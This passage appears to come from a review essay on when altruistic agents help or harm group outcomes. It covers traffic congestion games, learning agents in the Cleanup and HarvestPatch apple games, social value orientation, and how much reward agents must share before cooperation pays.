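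- Traffic is nonatomic and has a single origin and destination.
- The network is series-parallel, meaning that one can build it from single roads by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side.
- Delays rise smoothly and at least in proportion to any added traffic (in mathematical terms, they are convex).
- Drivers are either completely selfish or completely altruistic, and the two kinds may have access to different routes.

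If delays are polynomials of degree p, and a is the share of altruists, the index is

1 + p·min(a, 1 − a).

| Share of altruists | Index, linear delays | Index, fourth-power delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For comparison, the price of anarchy with only selfish drivers is 1.33 for linear delays and about 2.15 for fourth-power delays. With linear delays, when between one third and two thirds of the drivers are altruists, the most harm they can cause exceeds the most that selfishness can cause. Brown's title is based on this comparison, but it is not a claim about every network, because the two worst cases may occur on different networks.

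On series-parallel networks, the selfish drivers as a group never have a longer delay than they would if everyone were selfish. Any increase in total delay therefore falls on the altruists.

The harm on real roads is probably smaller than the fourth-power column suggests. Traffic engineers often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, in which delay equals the empty-road travel time multiplied by 1 + 0.15·(traffic/capacity)⁴. The limit in Brown's general theorem depends on the largest ratio between what a driver adds to the total delay and the driver's own delay. For this formula, the ratio is about 1.52 at full capacity. If no road could exceed its capacity, the theorem would limit the harm to about 26 percent, but overloaded roads have higher ratios.

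The theorem also applies to road tolls. A toll equal to the extra delay a driver causes others makes a selfish driver choose as an altruist would. If only some drivers respond to such a toll, the result is the same mixture of drivers and the same possible harm.

### When more altruists always help

Brown's three roads closely resemble the resources in Chen's favourable result, where each player also picks one. The important difference is that the altruists are not allowed to use road 3. If they were, they would take it instead of road 1, and the average would stay at 1.

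Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that on series-parallel networks, turning a few selfish drivers into altruists never raises the total delay, whatever the share of altruists already on the road. They assume that all drivers have access to the same routes, that every route the roads could form is open, and that delays are polynomials without negative coefficients.

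They give an example of harm for each condition. In the first, which again uses Brown's construction, altruists cannot use one of three parallel roads, and the total delay can rise from 2 to 2 + d, where d is the degree of the delay function. In the second, all drivers have the same routes, but drivers who take a certain road in the first half of the trip cannot take a certain road in the second half. Two units of selfish traffic split evenly between two routes, each with a delay of 2. When half of the drivers become altruists, they move to a separate road with a delay of 3. The selfish drivers combine the first part of one old route with the second part of the other and still have a delay of 2, so the total delay rises from 4 to 5.

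The rule about combinations matters because forbidding a combination can recreate Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) uses a version with 200 commuters who start from two places. Adding a link with no delay raises the total travel time at equilibrium from 300 to 400, although the best possible total is still 300.

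On networks that are not series-parallel, altruists can do harm even if everyone may use every route. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) give conditions for predicting their effect on a particular network. They assume that each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic raised to a power that is the same for every road.

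Altruists help if all routes pass through the same junctions in the same order and differ only in which parallel road they take between one junction and the next. In that case, altruists replace selfish drivers on the existing routes without pushing others onto worse routes.

Altruists have no effect if all routes take the same time when empty. Suppose two roads have delays of x and 2x, where x is the share of traffic on that road. Selfish drivers put two thirds of the traffic on the first road, which makes the delays equal. Altruists also count the delay they cause others, which doubles the total for each road, so they choose the same split.

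A few altruistic drivers increase total travel time if they take a route that selfish drivers avoid and lose more time than the other drivers save. Yi and Wei prove this for linear delays, under some technical conditions on the routes already in use. In their example, a Braess network with an added direct road, the total delay rises as the share of altruists grows from zero to about 5 percent, then starts to fall. With a different delay on the direct road, altruists lower the total overall. A small trial of altruistic vehicles could therefore be misleading about the effect of a large fleet.

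Yi and Wei also prove that, if delays are convex, a central controller who routes all the altruists produces the same equilibria as altruists who choose independently. The controller takes the selfish drivers' routes as given, as Brown's altruists do. Central control alone therefore does not prevent the harm. The controller would also have to commit to routes in advance and account for how the selfish drivers would respond.

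### Harmful altruism outside traffic

Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, looked for similar effects in large populations whose members either cooperate or defect. Let u be the share that cooperates. In the notation of their payoff table, R is the payoff for joint cooperation, P for joint defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The average payoff is

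W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

Altruists cooperate if cooperating would raise W and defect if it would lower W. Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can do harm only if W is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards. In that case, the average payoff falls at first as cooperation spreads and may recover only when many agents cooperate.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 21, P = 20, T = 22 and S = 1. The average payoff is 20 when everyone defects, falls to about 16 when 47 percent cooperate, and rises to 21 when everyone cooperates. At the minimum, altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting because a small change in the share of cooperators barely affects the average payoff. If altruists make up at least 47 percent of the population, this minimum is an equilibrium, with an average payoff 20 percent lower than under universal defection.

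This seems a much weaker warning than Brown's. The altruists are indifferent only at the bottom of the curve, and a slight disturbance gives them a reason to move further in the same direction. Learners that adjust their behaviour to raise W would therefore leave that point.

Hill and colleagues also use a strict measure of harm, dividing the value of the worst equilibrium with altruists by the value of the best one without them. In a stag hunt, this ratio can be below 1 even with no altruists, because selfish players already have a good and a bad equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem because selfish players have only one equilibrium.

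When the graph of W bends downwards, altruists cannot lower the average payoff. For example, with R = 3, P = 2, T = 6 and S = 1, the average payoff rises from 2 to 3.125 as the share of altruists grows from zero to three quarters. With the payoffs from the earlier sections (R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0), W is the straight line 1 + 2u, so every additional cooperator raises the average payoff.

### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

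The results differ in who can use which resources, whether individual players are large enough to affect the outcome, and what the authors compare the equilibrium with.

| Result | Setting | Comparison | Effect of altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, one resource each | Atomic, same choices for all | Best possible total | Limit on the worst case falls from 4/3 to 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, sets of resources | Atomic, equal weights | Best possible total | Worst case rises from 2.5 to 3 |
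| Brown | Nonatomic, series-parallel, unequal access | Everyone selfish | Total can rise by half with linear delays |
| Hill and Brown | Nonatomic, series-parallel, all routes open to all | Slightly fewer altruists | Total never rises |
| Yi and Wei | Nonatomic, a particular network | Everyone selfish | Can help, harm or do nothing |
| Hill and colleagues | Large population, two strategies | Best equilibrium of selfish agents | Harm only if the average payoff is convex |

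The results appear to conflict most sharply for populations made up entirely of altruists. These populations can end up with three times the lowest possible delay in Chen and colleagues' atomic games, but they always reach the optimum in Brown's nonatomic games. The results differ because of the size of the players. Each of the three players in the atomic example has to move all of its traffic or none, and no single player can lower the total delay by moving. If each player were a stream of small drivers, moving a few of them to the short route would lower the total delay at once.

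A falling price of anarchy also doesn't guarantee an improvement on every network, because it only limits how far the worst equilibrium can be from the optimum. Altruists might still make some networks worse. In *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues extended their earlier study to nonatomic traffic. By Brown's account, they showed that more altruists always improve the worst case on parallel roads that are open to everyone. Later work by Brown and Marden showed that altruists never raise the total travel time on any network of this kind.

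Access to routes seems the most useful thing for a designer to check. A fleet of altruistic vehicles that may use only certain roads is in the same position as Brown's altruists, and making the vehicles more altruistic would not solve the problem.

### Whether learners reach these equilibria

Nearly all of these theorems describe a state that the players have already reached, but an atomic game with altruists may have no pure equilibrium to reach. Hoefer and Skopalik (2008), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with three selfish players, one altruist and two identical resources. The delay on each resource is 4 for one user, 8 for two, 9 for three and 11 for four.

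If two players are on each resource, the total delay is 32. The altruist moves to the other resource, which makes the split three to one and lowers the total to 31. A selfish player on the crowded resource can then cut its delay from 9 to 8 by moving. This restores the even split, so the altruist moves again, and the cycle repeats forever.

The cycle depends on delays leveling off after the second user. With linear delays, Hoefer and Skopalik prove that a pure equilibrium exists for any mixture of altruism levels. Players who take turns making any change that improves their own objective will eventually reach one, although the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the game. The proof assumes that players know exactly what each change would do, while a learner has to estimate this from experience.

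Chen and colleagues show that in linear congestion games where all players have the same weight w, average total delay stays within the (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) limit even if play never settles down, provided the players' average regret disappears over time. Vanishing regret means that in the long run, no player would have done noticeably better by always making the same choice. The better bound for players who pick one resource each does not apply to these learners, because it holds only for pure equilibria.

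Simulations with learning drivers show effects that equilibrium analysis misses. Michailidis and colleagues modelled commuters as selfish Q-learners, some of whom learned faster than others, and measured the "Price of Learning", the ratio of total delay at each moment to the lowest possible total delay. In their model of the Amsterdam metro, a line that opened in 2018 reduces the gap between western and eastern commuters' average costs at equilibrium from 27 to 13.75, and a future connection reduces it to 4.52. In the simulations, however, expansions could widen inequality because fast learners benefited from new routes before others adapted.

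In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced a third of the drivers in a simulated city with deep Q-learning vehicles and gave these vehicles one of six objectives, including selfish, altruistic and malicious ones. The effect on the remaining drivers varied greatly with the objective, and some objectives were harder to learn than others.

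Altruism is probably one of the harder objectives to learn in heavy traffic. A selfish driver can learn from its own travel time, but an altruist needs to know how much it slows everyone else. If its reward is the total delay, its own effect is a tiny part of a total that thousands of other drivers also change. The theorems avoid this credit assignment problem by assuming that every altruist already knows how much it delays others. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) argues for adding a reward based on the delay a vehicle causes for others. Its test network has only two routes, a short one without priority and a slightly longer one with priority, so each vehicle's effect is much easier to measure than it would be in a city.

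## Gathering and cleaning games with varied social preferences

Agents that learn in a simulated world don't know at first how their actions affect others, unlike the altruists in the traffic theorems. To cooperate, they must discover a long series of moves whose benefit may come much later and go to someone else. Researchers often study this problem with two games about collecting apples. McKee and colleagues used both to ask whether a population does better when its members care about others to different degrees.

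### Two ways to run out of apples

In both games, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it and earns 1 point for each apple it picks. It can also fine another agent with a beam, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that fires it.

In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches. A picked apple can grow back only while others remain in its patch, so an empty patch stays empty for the rest of the game. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) gives the growth rates for a six-player version.

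| Apples left in the patch | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

One spot can therefore yield about 25 apples per game if the agents always leave three other apples in the patch, but only about one if they leave a single apple.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used the other game, Cleanup, along with Harvest, the forerunner of HarvestPatch. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river some distance from the orchard. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. Agents can remove waste only at close range, so they have to leave the orchard to clean. In the 2018 version, the waste starts just above that level, so nobody can earn a point until someone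 cleans.

### Why selfish learners fail

In HarvestPatch, an agent that finds the last apple in a patch gains a point by taking it. If it leaves the apple, the patch can recover, but only if the other four agents leave it too, and all five then compete for the later harvest. In Cleanup, an agent earns nothing for cleaning, and whoever is in the orchard collects the apples that grow as a result.

McKee and colleagues' selfish populations lost points at first because they fined each other constantly. They soon learned to stop, but they did not learn to spare the apple patches consistently or to keep the river clean. Both are harder to learn because the results of an action are delayed. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets its reward at once, while the loss is spread over hundreds of later steps.

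Language models have a similar difficulty. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested recent models in versions of both games. The agents cleaned actively at first but left more of the work to others in later trials. They saw only their own apple rewards, so they could overlook how much the group's cleaning had contributed to those rewards.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues' remedy was inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards that economists had proposed to explain human behaviour. In a group of N agents, agent i maximises

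Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term is a penalty for earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term is a penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. Because agents rarely pick apples at the same moment, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less.

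Suppose one agent has 10 points and the other four have none. With β = 0.05, guilt subtracts 0.5 from the first agent's utility. With α = 5, envy lowers the utility of each of the others by 12.5. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with these two values. In the earlier weighted sum, guilt puts a positive weight on the reward of anyone poorer, and envy puts a negative weight on the reward of anyone richer, so an envious agent is competitive towards those ahead of it.

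Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, and envy mainly in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned far more than groups of selfish agents, and two of the five regularly cleaned. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could sustain the apple supply by fining those who took too many. The fines cancelled out a large part of the group's gain.

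When the researchers delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefits disappeared. This supports their explanation that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because an agent that takes too much incurs a penalty long before the apples run out. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, and nearly the whole group had to be guilty for cooperation to last.

The Cleanup result has not carried over well to smaller groups. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a four-player version. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained ten pairs of inequity-averse agents in a version where the cleaning beam failed half the time, and both agents learned to clean in only two of the pairs. Both papers used inequity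 aversion as a baseline for a new method, so it may have been tuned less carefully than in the work of Hughes and colleagues.

### Social value orientation as an angle

Inequity-averse agents always prefer equal rewards. McKee and colleagues wanted agents that could also prefer to earn more or less than others, and gave each one a social value orientation, the preferred ratio of rewards mentioned earlier. They express the current ratio as an angle,

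θ = arctan(r̄ / r),

where r is the agent's own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others in its group. The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it earns nothing while others earn something. Each agent has a target angle and maximises

U = r − k·|target − θ|,

where k sets how much the target matters.

Suppose an agent in Cleanup has a target of 75° and k = 0.1. It has recently earned 2 points, the same as the average for the others, so its angle is 45°. The gap of 30° is 0.52 radians, so the agent loses 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.052. If it picks an apple at that step, its objective is 1 − 0.052 = 0.948. The loss is small compared with an apple, but it recurs at every step and would total about 52 points over 1,000 steps. The loss would be zero if the others earned 3.73 times as much as the agent, since arctan(3.73) is 75°.

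The angle depends only on how the group divides its rewards. It is 45° whether every agent earns 1 point or 100, so an agent with a 45° target prefers the richer group only because it collects more apples itself. An agent with a 0° target is slightly competitive because it loses reward whenever others earn anything, although McKee and colleagues use it as their selfish case.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler objective, r·cos θ + r̄·sin θ, where θ is now the agent's fixed orientation. Up to scale, this is the familiar weighted sum, the agent's own reward plus tan θ times the others' average reward. Here an agent at 45° does gain when everyone earns more.

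### Uniform and varied populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each match, so agents kept meeting different partners. For each of the two games they trained 12 uniform populations, four with every target at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also trained 80 varied populations, 16 for each of five average targets. Within a varied population, the targets followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

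The table gives the average total reward after training, with the equality score described earlier, which is 1 when all agents earn the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
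| Varied, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, the varied populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much reward as the uniform altruists and shared it far more equally. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned a third more than any other type of population, but a few agents received most of the reward.

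McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's reward. In HarvestPatch it averaged 27.8 across all varied populations and 15.8 across all uniform ones, and in Cleanup it averaged 14.4 and 4.2. These medians suggest that the totals in the table are sums over all 30 agents. If so, the average altruist in HarvestPatch earned about 52 points, while the median altruist could have earned only about 6.

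The researchers then watched one successful varied population with an average target of 75° in each game. In the cleaning game, agents with higher targets removed more waste and more often left for the river while they could still see apples to pick. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread the picking over more patches.

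### Many givers and a few takers

The agents in a group of uniform altruists can't all reach their target. An agent's angle is 90° only if it earns nothing while others earn something, so at least one agent has to take the apples. The group therefore split, as described earlier, into many givers and a few takers.

The formula explains why this split is stable. The table compares two ways for a group of five to divide its apples.

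| Target of all five agents | Gap if all earn the same | Gap if one agent takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 45° for each agent, 225° in total | 0° for each giver, 90° for the taker, 90° in total |
| 75° | 30° for each agent, 150° in total | 15° for each giver, 75° for the taker, 135° in total |

At a target of 90°, the split puts the givers exactly at their target, and picking any apple would move a giver away from it. The taker is far from its target, but the apples it gets make up for this.

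A giver with a target of 75° overshoots it if it has no apples. Picking a few brings it closer to the target and also earns it points. Lowering the target a little therefore gives every agent a reason to harvest, even if all the targets are identical.

The split probably does less harm in HarvestPatch than in Cleanup. An altruist in HarvestPatch helps by leaving apples alone, because a patch lasts longer when fewer agents pick from it. In Cleanup, the group needs the altruist to clean, but an altruist that does nothing still has an angle of 90° as long as another agent earns a point.

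Agents with other benevolent objectives divided the work in the same way. Wei and colleagues gave both agents in each pair the average of their rewards, and in all ten runs one agent did all the cleaning. Selfish pairs also divided the work this way, but their equality score was 0.34, compared with 0.06 for the pairs that shared rewards. The sharing pairs earned 0.18 points per step, and the selfish pairs earned 0.12.

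Wei and colleagues' own method gave the agents an objective that also values fairness,

U = (0.3·r₁^ρ + 0.7·r₂^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where r₁ is the agent's own reward and r₂ its partner's. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and an agent would rather have 0 for itself and 20 for its partner, worth 14, than 10 each, worth 10. At ρ = 0.2, the value Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, the unequal division is worth only 3.4 and the equal one is still worth 10.

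With this objective, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, equality rose to 0.77, and the pair earned 0.31 points per step. These pairs spent only slightly more time cleaning than the sharing pairs, so two part-time cleaners kept the orchard growing much better than one full-time cleaner did. Wei and colleagues also found that equality collapsed when they made the agents extremely altruistic, even if the agents also had some preference for fairness.

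Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained groups of seven agents in short games of 100 steps. When every agent was trained to maximise the group's total reward, two agents harvested, the other five cleaned or did nothing, and the group picked about 40 apples. The group picked about 120, and shared the rewards almost equally, when every agent was trained to maximise the sum of the logarithms of all seven rewards. The logarithm makes an extra apple count for more when it goes to an agent that has few. With this objective, agents that gave others a weight of 0.7 did better than agents that weighted everyone equally.

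### How much of the gain comes from diversity

McKee and colleagues attribute the success of their varied populations to the variety of preferences. The gap in Cleanup between 1,938.5 and 563.8 is too large to be chance, but the varied and uniform populations differ in average target as well as spread. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so it is unclear which difference produced the gap.

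Raising the average from 60° to 75° multiplied the total by six among varied populations in Cleanup. Raising it another 15°, to 90°, could plausibly have a large effect too, especially because agents at exactly 90° have no reason beyond the points to pick an apple.

Uniform and varied populations can be compared directly only at an average of 45°. In HarvestPatch, the varied populations earned 15 percent more, 764.1 against 665.9. But their totals varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 236, and there were only four uniform populations, so this is at best weak evidence that diversity raised the total. In Cleanup, both kinds earned almost nothing, and the varied populations did not get the river cleaned.

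McKee and colleagues also tested whether populations with a wider spread of targets did better. In HarvestPatch, these populations had a slightly higher median reward when the average target was high (p = 0.03). In Cleanup, where varied populations had their greatest success, the spread had no significant effect (p = 0.30). But the range they tested was narrow. With an average of 75° and the widest spread, about two thirds of agents would have targets between 64° and 86°, so even the most varied populations consisted almost entirely of strongly benevolent agents.

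The comparison of medians is also inconclusive, because it pools populations with very different averages and because two thirds of the uniform populations had targets of 0° or 45°, which fail in Cleanup with or without variety.

McKee and colleagues also chose k by testing several values on uniform altruists. They used 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup, the values that gave the highest total. This favours the altruists, so it may have contributed to their win in HarvestPatch and makes their loss in Cleanup more striking. Populations with lower targets might have done better with another value.

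The experiment shows that a population of strongly but not completely altruistic agents can do very well in Cleanup. Diversity may still help, and testing a uniform population at 75° would show whether the agents also need to differ.

### Later tests of diversity

Later papers repeat the original conclusion more often than they test it. For example, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that groups with varied preferences earn more in Cleanup than uniform ones.

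In a 2021 study, McKee and colleagues trained populations of four agents in HarvestPatch, either with every target at 45° or with targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, which have the same average. They then estimated how often two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same situation. The estimate was 0.37 for the varied populations and 0.30 for both the uniform populations and agents without any target. Varied preferences therefore produced more varied behaviour, but the comparison did not cover rewards.

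Another experiment in that study increased variety by training more agents together, without giving them social preferences. As the population grew from one agent to eight, the chance of two agents acting differently rose from 0 to 0.49. Rewards in HarvestPatch did not change significantly, at 191.6 points per agent for the smallest population and 184.2 for the largest. Varied behaviour alone therefore does not solve the dilemma, though varied preferences might still help.

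Madhushani and colleagues tested whether training with varied partners helps an agent. They trained agents with orientations from −15° to 75°, froze them, and trained a new selfish agent to play against them. They then tested the new agent with partners it hadn't trained with and scored it from 0 (the worst agent) to 1 (the best). In a stag hunt it scored 0.876, slightly above the 0.856 of an agent trained against selfish partners, and it had learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In a prisoner's dilemma it scored 0.738, below the other agent's 0.777. Each of its training partners had learned either to cooperate or to defect whatever the other player did, so the new agent learned to defect, like the selfish agent among Tennant and colleagues' utilitarians.

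### Who ends up cleaning

One well-documented effect of differences in preference is that they determine which agents do the work. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (April 2026), Gao and Ventresca placed agents on a social network and added the rewards of selected neighbours to each agent's own. When agents valued all their neighbours' rewards, those with the most connections valued the rewards of the most other agents. On a star network, the central agent valued five rewards equally, including its own, while each outer agent valued only its own and the centre's.

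The central agent became a full-time cleaner in all five training runs and picked almost no apples. On the other networks, at least one of the best-connected agents also did most of the cleaning and earned the least.

Gao and Ventresca reversed the roles by changing whom the agents valued. When each agent valued only the neighbours that linked it to the most central member of the network, the central agents harvested and did almost no cleaning. When agents valued only neighbours with whom they formed a triangle, at least one member of each triangle always became a cleaner. Agents outside the triangles did no cleaning and relied on the cleaning of others.

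In Harvest, the best-connected agents often fined others heavily while collecting little themselves, which Gao and Ventresca interpret as protecting their neighbours' apples. On the star network, the central agent learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fined each other indiscriminately, and the group earned less than on any other network.

These results suggest that diverse preferences could help by giving agents a reason to take different roles, whereas uniform altruists have to sort themselves into cleaners and harvesters by chance. But Gao and Ventresca studied behaviour and did not test whether the differences raised the group's total. The roles were also very unequal, and the agents that cared about the largest number of others usually did worst.

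People tend to solve Cleanup by taking turns. In the 2025 study by Hughes and colleagues, groups of five cooperated when they could see who had cleaned, but largely failed to when they were anonymous. The researchers then trained agents that disliked having cleaned less than their peers and, to a lesser extent, disliked having cleaned much more. These agents also took turns when they could identify each other and failed to when they could not. The added motive was based on each agent's share of the cleaning and gave no weight to the others' rewards.

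## How much reward agents must share before cooperation pays

In the cleaning games, the agents that kept the river clean often earned little or nothing. One way to reward them is for all the agents to agree in advance to pass part of their rewards to each other. Even a selfish agent then has a reason to clean, because it receives part of what the others pick. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out the smallest share of their rewards that agents must pass on before cooperating becomes the better choice for each of them.

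In the basic scheme, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward, the retained share, and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents j. Dividing by s gives the familiar weighted sum, with a weight of (1 − s)/((n − 1)·s) on each other agent's reward. The agents stay selfish, however. They care only about what they receive, and the rewards really change hands.

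The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate, whatever the others do. Willis and colleagues define it for games in which an agent always raises the total reward by cooperating, sometimes gains by defecting, and would rather have everyone cooperate than everyone defect. With n agents, s* lies between 1/n and 1, where 1 means that the agents share nothing. At 1/n, every agent receives an equal part of the total, so each gains from anything that raises it.

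### Three games for two players

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent whose partner cooperates receives 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4s. If the partner defects, the agent receives 4(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when 4(1 − s) ≥ 1. Both conditions simplify to s ≤ 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the agent is indifferent, and below it cooperation is dominant. This matches the earlier threshold of w = 1/3, because an agent that keeps three quarters of its reward and receives a quarter of its partner's gives the partner's reward a third as much weight as its own.

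Willis and colleagues also calculate the level for a version of the stag hunt and for Chicken, in which the worst outcome is that neither player gives way.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates (cooperator, defector) | Both defect | Binding condition | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 3 ≥ 4s and 4(1 − s) ≥ 1 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 3 ≥ 4s + (1 − s) | 2/3 |
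| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 3(1 − s) ≥ 1 | 2/3 |

The stag hunt discussed earlier, in which foraging always yields a reward of 3, has no self-interest level because joint foraging remains an equilibrium however much weight each agent gives the other's reward.

### Larger groups and public goods

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a public goods game. Each of n players has $1 and may put any part of it into a fund, which multiplies the contributions and splits the result equally among the players. The multiplier is k₁ for the first part of each contribution and a lower k₂ for the rest, and both are between 1 and n.

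A player who contributes a dollar bears only s dollars of the cost, because it then passes on less to the other players. It gets back k/n dollars, since the fund pays everyone the same amount and the players' transfers out of those payments cancel out. Contributing therefore pays if s is less than k/n.

Suppose there are five players, with a multiplier of 3 for the first 50 cents each contributes and 2 for the rest. If each player keeps more than 60 percent of its rewards, nobody contributes and each ends up with $1. If each keeps between 40 and 60 percent, each contributes 50 cents and ends up with $2. If each keeps less than 40 percent, each contributes everything and ends up with $2.50. With 50 players and the same multipliers, the two thresholds fall to 6 and 4 percent, because each player receives a much smaller part of what its own contribution produces.

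### The selfishness level

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines an older measure, which adds α times the group's total payoff to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when 3 + 6α ≥ 4 + 4α, so the level is 1/2. At that level, each player again gives the partner's reward a third as much weight as their own.

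In the stag hunt, the two measures differ. Joint hunting is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0, although two selfish players may well fail to hunt together. Willis and colleagues require more sharing, because they want cooperation to be the better choice even for a player who expects the others to defect.

Apt and Schäfer also found games with an infinite selfishness level, including a tragedy of the commons in which players choose how much of a shared resource to use. When the group's total is near its maximum, a player that uses slightly more reduces that total very little but clearly gains, so no finite α prevents the overuse. Agents that harvest apples can also take slightly too many, so a retained share that stops them from stripping the orchard may still leave some overharvesting.

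### Estimating the level from trained agents

A grid game has too many policies to compare one by one, so Willis and colleagues trained agents at different retained shares and looked for the share at which cooperation began. The researchers used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of agents. Cleanup and Commons Harvest, which resembles HarvestPatch, had seven agents each, and Externality Mushrooms had five.

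Training began with one agent, and the researchers added the others one at a time, with every agent keeping all of its own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four did well, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. The researchers then lowered the share of its reward that each agent kept, step by step, always continuing from the agents' existing policies. This was a deliberately hard test, because agents had to abandon an established selfish equilibrium to cooperate. If they did so at some retained share, that equilibrium probably no longer held there. Each step lasted 9,000 games, and the researchers ran the whole procedure five times.

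The table gives the average total reward and its standard deviation over the five runs, for retained shares near the threshold.

| Retained share | Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 ± 504 |

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward an agent could keep without the group's total reward falling significantly below the best total. The level was between 29 and 33 percent in Commons Harvest and between 25 and 29 percent in Cleanup. An agent that keeps 29 percent gives about 12 percent to each of the six others, so it values each of their rewards about two fifths as much as its own.

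The estimate for Commons Harvest looks fairly solid, because the total nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29 and the runs become much more alike. In Cleanup, the total rises more gradually, and the researchers ruled out 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06, using a threshold of 0.1. The more common threshold of 0.05 would have given the same estimate for both games.

Sharing also changed the division of labour in Cleanup. In one recorded run, three selfish agents cleaned at the start and left when apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples. At a retained share of 0.25, such a cleaner receives 12.5 percent of the total reward from the apples the other six agents pick. If those six pick equal amounts, each ends up with 14.6 percent.

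### Preferring cooperation and finding it

Agents can fail to learn to cooperate even when it is in their own interest, as in Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points divided equally among all five agents. A selfish agent gets more immediately from a red mushroom than from its 0.4-point share of a green one. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats green ones also gets a share later, when others eat the new ones.

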